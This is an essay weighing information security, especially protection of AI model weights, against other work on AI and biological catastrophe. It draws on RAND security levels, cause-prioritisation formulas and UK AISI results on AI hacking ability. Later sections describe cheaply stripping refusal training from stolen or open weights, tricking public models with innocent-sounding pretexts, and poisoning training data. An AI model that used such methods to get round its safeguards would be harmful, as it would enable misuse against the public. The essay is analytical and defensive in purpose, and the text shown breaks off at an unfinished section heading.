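# How to weigh information security against other ways of reducing AI and biological risk

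## What is information security, and how can it be compared with other causes?

NIST, the US standards institute, defines information security as the protection of information, and of the systems that hold it, against "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". Banks, hospitals and armies have practised it for decades, mostly to protect themselves. More recently, some people who want to prevent global catastrophes (events that kill or harm people on a worldwide scale) have come to see it as a cause in its own right. They worry in particular about the security of the most advanced AI models and of biological knowledge that would help someone start a pandemic. The worst outcomes they have in mind are existential, meaning that humanity or its prospects would end.

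The dispute is mostly about which work should come first. An engineer who guards an AI company's servers isn't working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), screening orders for synthetic DNA, or improving hospital ventilation. Choosing between these kinds of work requires some idea of what security protects and from whom, and a common measure of how much good each does.

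### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

NIST's wording comes from US law, and the statute, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Definitions* (2011), goes on to name three aims.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. In AI, the obvious breach is the theft of a model. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) gives a less obvious example from biology. A researcher who studies defences against pathogens may record weak points in those defences in order to fix them, and someone planning an attack would want those notes. True information that becomes dangerous when it spreads is called an information hazard, and people who work on biological risk routinely produce it.

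Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter or destroy information. An attacker could add corrupted examples to an AI model's training data, so that the model learns behaviour its developer never wanted. In biology, an intruder could delete an entry from the list of dangerous sequences that a DNA manufacturer checks its orders against. An order for that sequence would then pass the manufacturer's check.

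OpenSSF's glossary entry *CIA Triad* describes availability as "timely and reliable access". According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, the WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including computers at health care organisations. Such an attack during an epidemic could cut doctors off from records and laboratories off from test results. An attack on an AI company might disable the system it uses to detect misuse of its models.

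The aims of information security can conflict. At the strictest level that RAND describes, engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, so the company gives up some availability to gain confidentiality. Most of the argument about catastrophes concerns confidentiality, and is mostly about the files that store AI models' weights.

### Model weights

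A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model does well on an enormous body of data. Afterwards, they hold more or less everything that the training produced.

Training an AI model costs far more than running it, so a thief who steals the weights avoids the main expense. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are old by the field's standards, but the large difference between the two costs matters more than the exact amounts. Besides the weights, RAND lists only two other things the thief needs: computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief may be able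 to infer from the weights.

A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can screen customers' questions, log them, and close the account of anyone who asks for help with a weapon. Somebody who runs a stolen copy elsewhere avoids these controls and can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

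The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so there is nothing left to steal. RAND therefore leaves these models out.

RAND concentrates on weights partly because they are easier to guard than an AI company's other secrets. They take up terabytes, so a defender has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a transfer, and most staff can do their jobs without access to the whole file. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models better, have neither advantage. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapts the same approach to them and notes that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

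### The five security levels

Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multifactor authentication |
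| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
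| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights in storage sit on a completely isolated network |

The line between SL4 and SL5 depends as much on the attacker's effort as on the attacker's identity. A leading intelligence agency can run SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year, but it reserves SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. RAND groups an odd mixture of outsiders and insiders under SL3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

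RAND's phrasing also weakens towards the top. Systems at the lower levels "can likely" thwart their attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, who have drafted a standard for that level, keep the word "plausibly". (RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it.)

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and asked how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. The levels are therefore useful terms for discussing security, but a claim that a company "is at SL3" is much less exact than a measurement.

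### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare causes commonly ask how big a problem is, how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and how much effort it already gets. These are scale, tractability and neglectedness. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives them exact definitions in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where tractability goes by the name of solvability. The definitions fit together so that their product is the quantity one wants:

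**Good done per extra person** = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The three terms in brackets are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra person.

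Neglectedness is the easiest of the three factors to calculate. One recruit enlarges a field of 50 people by 2% and a field of 1,000 by 0.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the effort on either problem would solve a tenth of it. If we apply the formula directly, one recruit would solve 0.2% of the small field's problem or 0.01% of the large field's.

A linear model is too simple, though. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort produces about the same progress. The two shares are then closer to 0.29% and 0.014%. The ratio between them stays close to twenty, because doubling a field of 1,000 takes twenty times as many people as doubling a field of 50.

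A twentyfold advantage does not settle the comparison by itself. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, so a twentyfold advantage is worth about 2.6 points. It regards a gap of three points or less between two problems as something of a close call. The larger field could also offset the advantage if its problem were twenty times as big.

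Neglectedness is especially hard to judge for security because it is unclear which efforts should count. AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their models and would do so even if nobody worried about catastrophe. 80,000 Hours calls such work indirect effort and usually leaves it out when assessing neglectedness. It adjusts for this work under tractability instead, since companies will already have tried many of the promising ideas. Counting only the few specialists concerned with catastrophe, without also lowering the tractability estimate, will make security look more promising than it is.

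### The next person, and the person who would have come anyway

The three factors are a proxy for what donors and workers want to know, which the essay *Evaluation Frameworks* calls the "true marginal impact" of their efforts. This is the good that the next person or dollar does, which can be far from the average. 80,000 Hours uses medicine as an example. The United States has over 850,000 doctors, who together do a great deal of good, but because there are already so many, one more adds little. In poor countries, where health care gets much less money, about $5,000 can save a life. Similarly, security might be indispensable to an AI company even if its two-hundredth security engineer makes hardly any difference.

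The comparison also depends on the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. If an engineer takes a security job at an AI company that would have hired somebody equally good the following week, the engineer contributes almost nothing, however important the job. Zabel and Muehlhauser account for this when they argue that a member of such a team could do a lot of good "if they are better than their replacement", or if they understand the particular dangers of AI better. They had some reason to think the replacement would often be worse, or missing. Open Philanthropy, the funder where they both worked, began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and had found nobody when they wrote. However, that is one employer with an unusual vacancy, and a reader who replied to the post had hired security consultants with no more than the normal trouble.

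### Where the formula misleads

Any version of the formula that assumes smooth returns fits security poorly, because thieves need only one way in. RAND stresses that extra spending against one kind of attack, such as malicious software, does not make up for a gap elsewhere, such as a bribed employee or a forgotten second copy of the weights. A company defending against a determined state might therefore complete most of the work and see little benefit until it closes the last gap, when the benefit would be large.

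80,000 Hours would handle this threshold with expected values, treating a 10% chance of solving a whole problem like the certainty of solving a tenth of it. That is reasonable, but estimating tractability then means guessing whether the field will ever cross the threshold. 80,000 Hours also thinks that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas, which is a difficulty here because much of the work of securing model weights happens inside a few companies. However, there are several thresholds, so a company that fails to stop a state may still stop every criminal gang.

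Extra work can also make a problem worse. The tractability term is then negative, and each additional person does more harm in a small field than in a large one. Abbey Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, argues for more work on security but lists, among the reasons against it, that it might concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike. Zabel and Muehlhauser expect the opposite effect, because they think theft would aggravate a race to build advanced AI. We can't use the formula to resolve this disagreement, and we can't draw conclusions from the size of the field until we know whether extra work helps or harms. 80,000 Hours gives a related warning that neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons.

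Some problems also depend on each other, as information security and alignment do. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggest that the leaders of an AI project will spend longer on safety checks if they are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime, so some of the value of alignment work depends on security. The value of security also depends on alignment, since a perfectly guarded model with bad aims is still dangerous. Scoring the two separately and ranking them misses this dependence. 80,000 Hours recommends that large groups ask how to divide their people among several problems and in which direction the present split should move.

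Where good data exist, analysts can skip the three factors and estimate directly what a given sum achieves, as health economists do. Nobody has such data for catastrophes that security has prevented. The formula is probably still worth using, mainly because people who use it have to say which of its terms they are guessing.

### How security became a candidate cause

The earliest item on the reading list of the Effective Altruism Forum's *Information security* page is a post by Zabel and Muehlhauser, dated 20 June 2019. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) They argued that theft would make a malicious or careless group more likely to be the first to use very powerful AI, and would worsen races in which developers deploy too soon. On biology, they feared that states with weapons programmes were also the most likely to carry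 out sophisticated cyberattacks. They estimated the demand at the time at about 3 to 15 people and called their conclusions tentative.

Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim took up the argument on the same forum on 2 May 2022, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They saw protecting AI companies from the attention of states as a core problem. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, were then the entire security team at the AI developer Anthropic.

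80,000 Hours added information security to its list of priority career paths in 2023. Its article *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reported that people at AI companies often described these jobs as very important and hard to fill. It also said that someone who failed to find a high-impact job would still have marketable skills. That is a good reason for an individual to risk entering the field, but it has no bearing on how much the world gains.

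RAND's levels followed in 2024 and gave the discussion a shared vocabulary. According to Chaver, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since adopted it in their safety policies. Her review is undated but must be later than RAND's report, which it discusses. She works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and describes the review as relatively shallow and the opinions as hers alone.

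The definition of information security work changed more than anything else between 2019 and Chaver's review. She starts from protection against unauthorised use, including use by AI systems. Her shortlist of neglected problems covers protecting models and algorithms, controlling who may use a model and for what, verifying what computers are being used for, getting work out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts, and detecting AI systems running without permission. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly chosen problem tends to score better than a broad one, as malaria does against global health. Scope matters here too, because dividing the scale of Chaver's whole list by the number of people guarding model weights would give an impressive but meaningless figure.

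## Does information security matter more as technology advances?

The broadest case for information security doesn't depend on any one technology. It runs roughly like this:

1. Technology raises the harm that a single person, group or state can do.
2. More and more of that power takes the form of information that people can copy, such as model weights or the genetic sequence of a virus.
3. Copying is cheap, and nobody can undo it.
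4. So the expected loss from a leak grows as technology advances.

The argument would need further premises to show that security deserves a larger share of the effort to prevent catastrophes. Two well-known sources for the argument's first premise reach other conclusions.

### Schneier's robber and Bostrom's urn

The security technologist Schneier (2013) observes in *Our Security Models Will Never Work* that technology makes both attackers and defenders more powerful, but that attackers usually benefit first. Schneier's *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (2012) illustrates this with a bank robber at the end of the horse-and-buggy era. The robber could drive off in a motorcar. The police had to decide that they needed a car, find the money, choose a model and train their officers, and if only one town did so, the robber could move to the next. There are exceptions, such as fingerprinting,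 which helped only the police, and radio, which helped the police more than it helped criminals.

Society has mostly survived this disadvantage because criminals couldn't do enough damage to bring it down. Schneier doubts this will last, since a small group can cause more destruction than ever before.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, no institution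 can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

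His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist who discovers this wants to keep it secret, but he can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, their students will try to guess the reason, and some will guess correctly. Careless staff will leak the secret, spies will take it abroad, and foreign scientists will discover it for themselves.

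Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and his definitions imply that secrecy would help with some far more than with others:

| Type | What goes wrong | What secrecy could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Keep the method from them for a time |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors have reason to use a devastating capability | Slow its spread to others, without changing the incentives of those who have it |
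| 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act | Almost nothing, because the act is ordinary and profitable |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | Little, and it may stop outsiders from checking the calculations |

The argument for security therefore applies to at most the first two types, though these matter most for stolen AI models and dangerous biology.

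### Can one attacker really do more harm?

The first premise is hard to deny when applied to states, since a single American nuclear test in 1954 released about as much energy as 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. It is much less certain for individuals and small groups. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists the usual examples (guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking, financial crashes) but says nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend for any of them. Bostrom himself notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

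Computer attacks have also done less harm than many people predicted. Leon Panetta, as US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, an essay from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, discusses why no such attack came. Two outbreaks of malicious software in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion of economic harm within six weeks. But official statistics in most developed countries tend not to attribute any deaths to cyberattacks. The closest thing to a death toll is a University of Minnesota estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in the United States from 2016 to 2021.

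The essay offers three explanations. First, people rarely rely entirely on computers for human safety. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled many flights, but the planes already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Second, few actors have had the most destructive tools. An operation like Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, takes years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure and some luck, and the states that can manage one consider retaliation before they act. Third, defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Both sides scan the internet for unpatched networks, and the result depends on who scans better and whether the networks' owners act on warnings.

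The Blavatnik School of Government essay treats the second of these explanations as the most worrying, because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier, and companies already sell capabilities that only leading states used to have. Its example is Pegasus, the phone-hacking tool of the Israeli firm NSO Group. Terrorists who obtained destructive tools might show none of the restraint that governments do.

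This record is more reassuring about sabotage than about theft. A pilot who can fly by hand protects passengers from a hacked control system, but no manual override protects people from a pathogen built from a stolen design. In at least one very dangerous case of theft, spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb. The theft mattered because it sped up the Soviet effort, which according to Bostrom would have succeeded within another year or two without the spies.

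### How much of the danger can be copied?

A description of a weapon is often not enough to build one. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce however good the drawings are. Ladish gives the F-35 fighter as an example of a huge loss, because the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, and China stole many of the designs and built a similar aircraft. But a terrorist group could not have used the same files, because it would have needed an aircraft industry to build anything from them.

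AI weakens this protection because a model can contain skill as well as facts. Until recently, breaking into a well-defended network required trained people, who can't be copied. Once a model can do it, the skill is stored in a file that can be copied, and the computers needed to run the model are easier to get than a team of experts. The second premise is therefore probably more true of AI than of any earlier technology, and it becomes truer as models become more skilled.

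The third premise is about as solid as any claim in this debate, but it supports both sides. Nobody can recall a copy, so a single failure is permanent. That also makes a secret hard to keep, because its defenders have to stop every attempt to steal it. Stolen weights may also give only a temporary advantage, since they lose value as rivals catch up, so protecting any particular model could matter less over time.

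The secrets most worth keeping are those that prevent a means of mass destruction from reaching millions of people. Suppose one person in a million would use such a means if they had it, which is lower than the figure Bostrom finds plausible. If 1,000 randomly chosen people have it, the chance that at least one would use it is about 0.1%. If ten million people have it, the chance is over 99.9%, and halving their number still leaves it above 99%.

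Bostrom thinks halving the number of people with such motives would cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by perhaps 5% or 10%. We are uncertain by several orders of magnitude about how destructive a new technology would be, and so about how many malicious users it would take to cause a catastrophe. Halving their number is a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 5% of a range of six orders and 10% of a range of three. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of people who know something dangerous. Security helps most when very few people know the secret to begin with, and it does little for material that has been on the internet for years.

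### What happens when both sides spend more?

So far the argument has been about how much harm a leak does. How often leaks happen depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that in several kinds of conflict, increased investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

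Their software example concerns zero days, which are flaws that attackers know about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random and independently of the other. Any flaw that the attacker finds has a probability of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of having escaped the defender, so:

**Expected zero days** = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*, where neither side can find more than *N* flaws

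For a system with ten flaws and two sides that make equal efforts, the formula gives these values:

| Flaws that each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few of a system's flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so each new flaw the attacker finds is likely to give them a new way in. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker mostly finds ones the defender already knows about. Similarly, an enemy can go around a wall that covers half of a border, so a wall along the whole border protects much more than twice as well.

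Defenders don't always catch up, because they have to be able to cover every line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship can do this against missiles, since its interceptors would get in one another's way. In that case, more missiles on both sides favour the attacker.

The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries overlap no more than chance would predict, that programmers add no new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Relaxing the first assumption helps the defender, because two sides using similar automated tools may find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero day. The second assumption is more worrying, because defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

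The table understates the risk to someone guarding model weights, though, because it counts flaws and an attacker may need only one. If each side finds exactly five of the ten flaws, there is a 99.6% chance that the attacker has at least one that the defender missed. If each finds nine, the chance is still 90%, so finding more flaws barely helps the defender if the attacker improves as much. Layers of defence help much more. If the attacker needs a flaw that the defender missed in each of four separate systems, and each side has found nine of the ten flaws in every system, the chance falls from 90% to about 66%. Stuxnet used four zero days, which suggests how much trouble a well-resourced attacker will take.

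The model also leaves out attacks that rely on tricking people. The hacking group Lapsus$ got into the chip designer Nvidia in 2022 by deceiving employees, and according to Ladish it needed no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention social engineering and attacks with pathogens as cases for future work, so their result may not apply to either.

By Ladish's account, defenders seem to have won a partial victory over the past quarter-century. When he asked his audience in 2024 who had suffered malicious software or some other compromise in the past year, very few raised their hands. He guessed that half would have in 2000. Microsoft, Apple, Google and others had put a great deal of work into making ordinary computers safer. A show of hands at a conference is weaker evidence than a survey, and Ladish adds that the most capable attackers kept pace. They can still get into almost any target, but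 they may spend millions of dollars on a zero day and lose it once somebody notices the attack and fixes the flaw. Because of that expense, even states have had to choose their targets. Whether that continues depends largely on how AI changes the price of these attacks.

### How fast AI is learning to attack

According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, AI systems completed apprentice-level hacking tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and later reached 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a more informative measure, the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability. That time was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

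In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

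These numbers are less certain than they look. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how much the models have improved. But the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model is left out. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, so the results understate what models could do with a higher limit. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI progress, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

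AISI has since moved to harder tests. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which the designers planted no route for an attacker to find. They spent five months on it and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

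A pass-or-fail test gives no doubling time, but this one bears on Ladish's point about price, because defenders who rely on making attacks expensive should worry when the computing costs $168. However, that is not the price of a real break-in, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no human defenders were watching, and one important Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no passwords.

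In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also says the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and reports that AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

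Such abilities also spread. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and that the gap has since narrowed. This spread requires no theft, and it weakens the Blavatnik School's second explanation, that few actors have the most destructive tools.

### How much the same systems help defenders

System owners can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws in their systems. AISI reports that defenders have made "significant advances in vulnerability discovery" with recent models, and the National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using AI for this purpose. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from defenders and covers only finding flaws. AISI gives doubling times for attack but no comparable rate for defence, so we can't tell from its figures which side is gaining.

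After a defender finds a flaw, someone still has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing, and install it on every affected machine. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out these steps and treats any flaw that the defender finds as closed. Publishing the fix can even help attackers, who may work backwards from it to find the flaw, then use that flaw against anyone who hasn't updated. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old systems that they can't patch. He admits that none of his advice is new, but thinks that the tools already exist and the need to use them has become more urgent.

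If AI speeds up discovery on both sides but procurement, testing and installation stay slow, attackers will do better for some years, even where the mathematics favours defenders in the end. Schneier's example of the police department and its car shows the same problem. The companies that build the most capable models are better placed than most defenders because they can run a new model on their own code before anyone outside has access to it, and they have a strong reason to act on what it finds. A few months' head start should matter a lot when open-weight models are less than a year behind, but theft of the new model would shorten it.

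### Why more harmful leaks don't make security the best cause

Suppose that all the premises hold and each leak does more harm than the last. The value of a piece of security work still depends on two other things:

**Good done by the work** = (harm from a leak) × (fall in the chance of a leak) × (share of the harm that would not have happened anyway)

The argument from technological progress is a reason to raise only the first factor. In an invented example, a leak today would do 100 units of harm, and a new security team would lower the chance of it by 2 percentage points. If all of that harm is avoidable, the team does 2 units of good. In ten years, a leak would do 1,000 units of harm, but attackers will have improved so much that the same team would lower the chance by just 0.1 percentage points. The team would then do 1 unit of good, half as much as today.

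The second factor could instead grow along with the first, because better attackers might turn a remote risk into a likely one that a competent team could largely remove. Zero Energy doesn't show which possibility is right. AISI's models got past controls that many organisations don't have, but nobody was on duty to notice the models. The third factor is lower for anything that others will soon discover or publish.

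Security could become much more valuable without being the best use of the next person or dollar, because the first premise raises the value of nearly everything that prevents catastrophes. If technology makes the worst pandemic ten times deadlier, protecting dangerous sequences becomes more valuable, but so do better masks, cleaner air and faster vaccines. The case for favouring security in particular depends on the second premise, that power increasingly comes from information rather than materials. Governments can guard enriched uranium, but when an attacker mainly needs a file, the few options left are guarding the file, controlling the computers that run it and preparing for a leak.

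Neither of the argument's two main sources recommends secrecy. Schneier recommends resilience, meaning systems that can survive devastating attacks, and he doubts that even this would do more than gain time. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure". He thinks only far more effective policing and global governance could protect the world against black balls in general, and he grants that both would carry very serious dangers.

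A stopgap may still be worth a lot. Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually, because it is much better to have the protection before the weapon. He expects that a dangerous biological technique might at first need special equipment and expertise, so that only people in certain laboratories could use it for several years. Screening applicants to those laboratories carefully would reduce the risk in that period and give others time to prepare more lasting defences. On this view, the value of keeping a secret for three years depends heavily on what vaccine developers, governments and AI researchers do in that time.

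## How could the theft of an AI model lead to catastrophe?

A stolen AI model harms no one until someone does something with it, so the case for guarding model weights depends on what people would do with stolen ones. In February 2024, Ladish said he expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial intellectual property from AI companies, but that the models of the time weren't powerful enough for this to be a catastrophe. Models have improved a great deal since then.

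People who worry about model theft have described four ways it could lead to catastrophe. Each requires a model powerful enough to do great harm and at least one other condition.

### A careless or malicious group gets a leading model

Suppose a company finishes training the most capable model in the world and plans to test it for six months before anyone uses it widely. In the first week, a foreign intelligence agency copies the weights, runs the model on its own computers and immediately uses it for hacking, weapons design or AI research. The agency could not have built this model, but it is now the first to use it seriously. Zabel and Muehlhauser had this kind of outcome in mind when they worried about who would first deploy very powerful AI.

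A thief who takes a model's weights as soon as training ends has exactly the same model as the developer on that day. This counts against the objection that thieves will always be behind, and that the main danger therefore comes from whoever trains a powerful model. But the thief may not be able to improve on the model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that the weights reveal a model's architecture but not much else about how to build a better one. However, if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief could get the secrets in them by questioning the model. Banerjee also thinks that anyone capable of stealing the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too.

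This route therefore requires a thief with enough computing power to run many copies of the model, and a use for it that succeeds before the developer's next model arrives. A large state is much more likely to have both than a criminal gang is. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, says in 80,000 Hours' podcast compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that a theft might put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. The gain is smaller if the thief would soon have caught up anyway.

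### Fear of theft makes the developer hurry

The threat of theft can also make the world less safe, whether or not anything is stolen. Zabel and Muehlhauser point out that the leaders of an AI project may cut safety checks short if they expect a theft, even when no rival is close behind.

Suppose a company is twelve months ahead of its rivals and wants to spend six of those months on testing. If nobody can steal the model, the company can finish testing and still be six months ahead. But if there is a 10% chance each month that someone steals the model, the chance of completing six months of testing without a theft is only 53%. The company's leaders might reasonably decide to test for only two months, which would raise that chance to 81%. If better security cut the monthly risk to 1%, they could test for the full six months with a 94% chance of avoiding theft.

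This only matters if the developer would have used the extra time to make the model safer. Zabel and Muehlhauser offer a prediction about how leaders will behave, and they give no example of a project that cut its tests short for fear of theft. There are more ordinary reasons to hurry. Stein-Perlman, in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a long series of short posts about the safety practices of AI companies, complains that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o, and relays a later report in the Financial Times that the company had slashed its testing time. Neither complaint has anything to do with thieves. Better security would remove one source of pressure and leave the rest in place. (Some people even argue that the threat of theft slows races, because it makes a leading model less profitable to build.)

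The leaders decide how long to test a model based on how secure they believe they are, and they may be wrong. If they are overconfident, they will take their time testing while a thief is already running the model elsewhere.

### The thief removes the safeguards against misuse

A thief can avoid the developer's filters and account bans by running a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. One common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer.

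Palisade Research, the non-profit that Ladish runs, spent a few hundred dollars undoing this training in Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released publicly. Ladish says Llama 2 wasn't very capable, so the experiment didn't produce anything very dangerous. But it showed that refusals could be cheap to remove even from a model that had been expensive to build. This is to be expected, because most of a model's cost goes into giving it knowledge and skill, and refusal training mostly changes which of them it will use.

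The situation with open-weight models is not much better in 2026, and there is still little research on safeguards for models that anyone can modify. *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The essay also says over a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, have backed an open letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic didn't back it, and says it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

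Theft matters here only if the stolen model offers much more help than a malicious person could get elsewhere. The stolen copy adds little if people can easily trick the public version into answering by inventing an innocent reason for the question, or can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. A thief gains more from escaping the developer's safeguards when those safeguards work well.

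The thief, or whoever ends up with the copy, must also want to cause a disaster. The people most able to steal from a well-defended company work for states, which usually have something to lose, and a sophisticated state hacker would have no obvious reason to post the weights online for anybody to use. But a government that steals a model may not be able to keep it. Ladish notes that attackers have broken into both the FBI and the National Security Agency, the main American electronic spying agency.

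Nevo says he is most concerned about someone stealing a model to build a weapon. That person doesn't need the newest model, unlike a thief who wants to lead the world in AI. If a model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so a few months later, when its developer has released a better one.

### The thief skips the precautions

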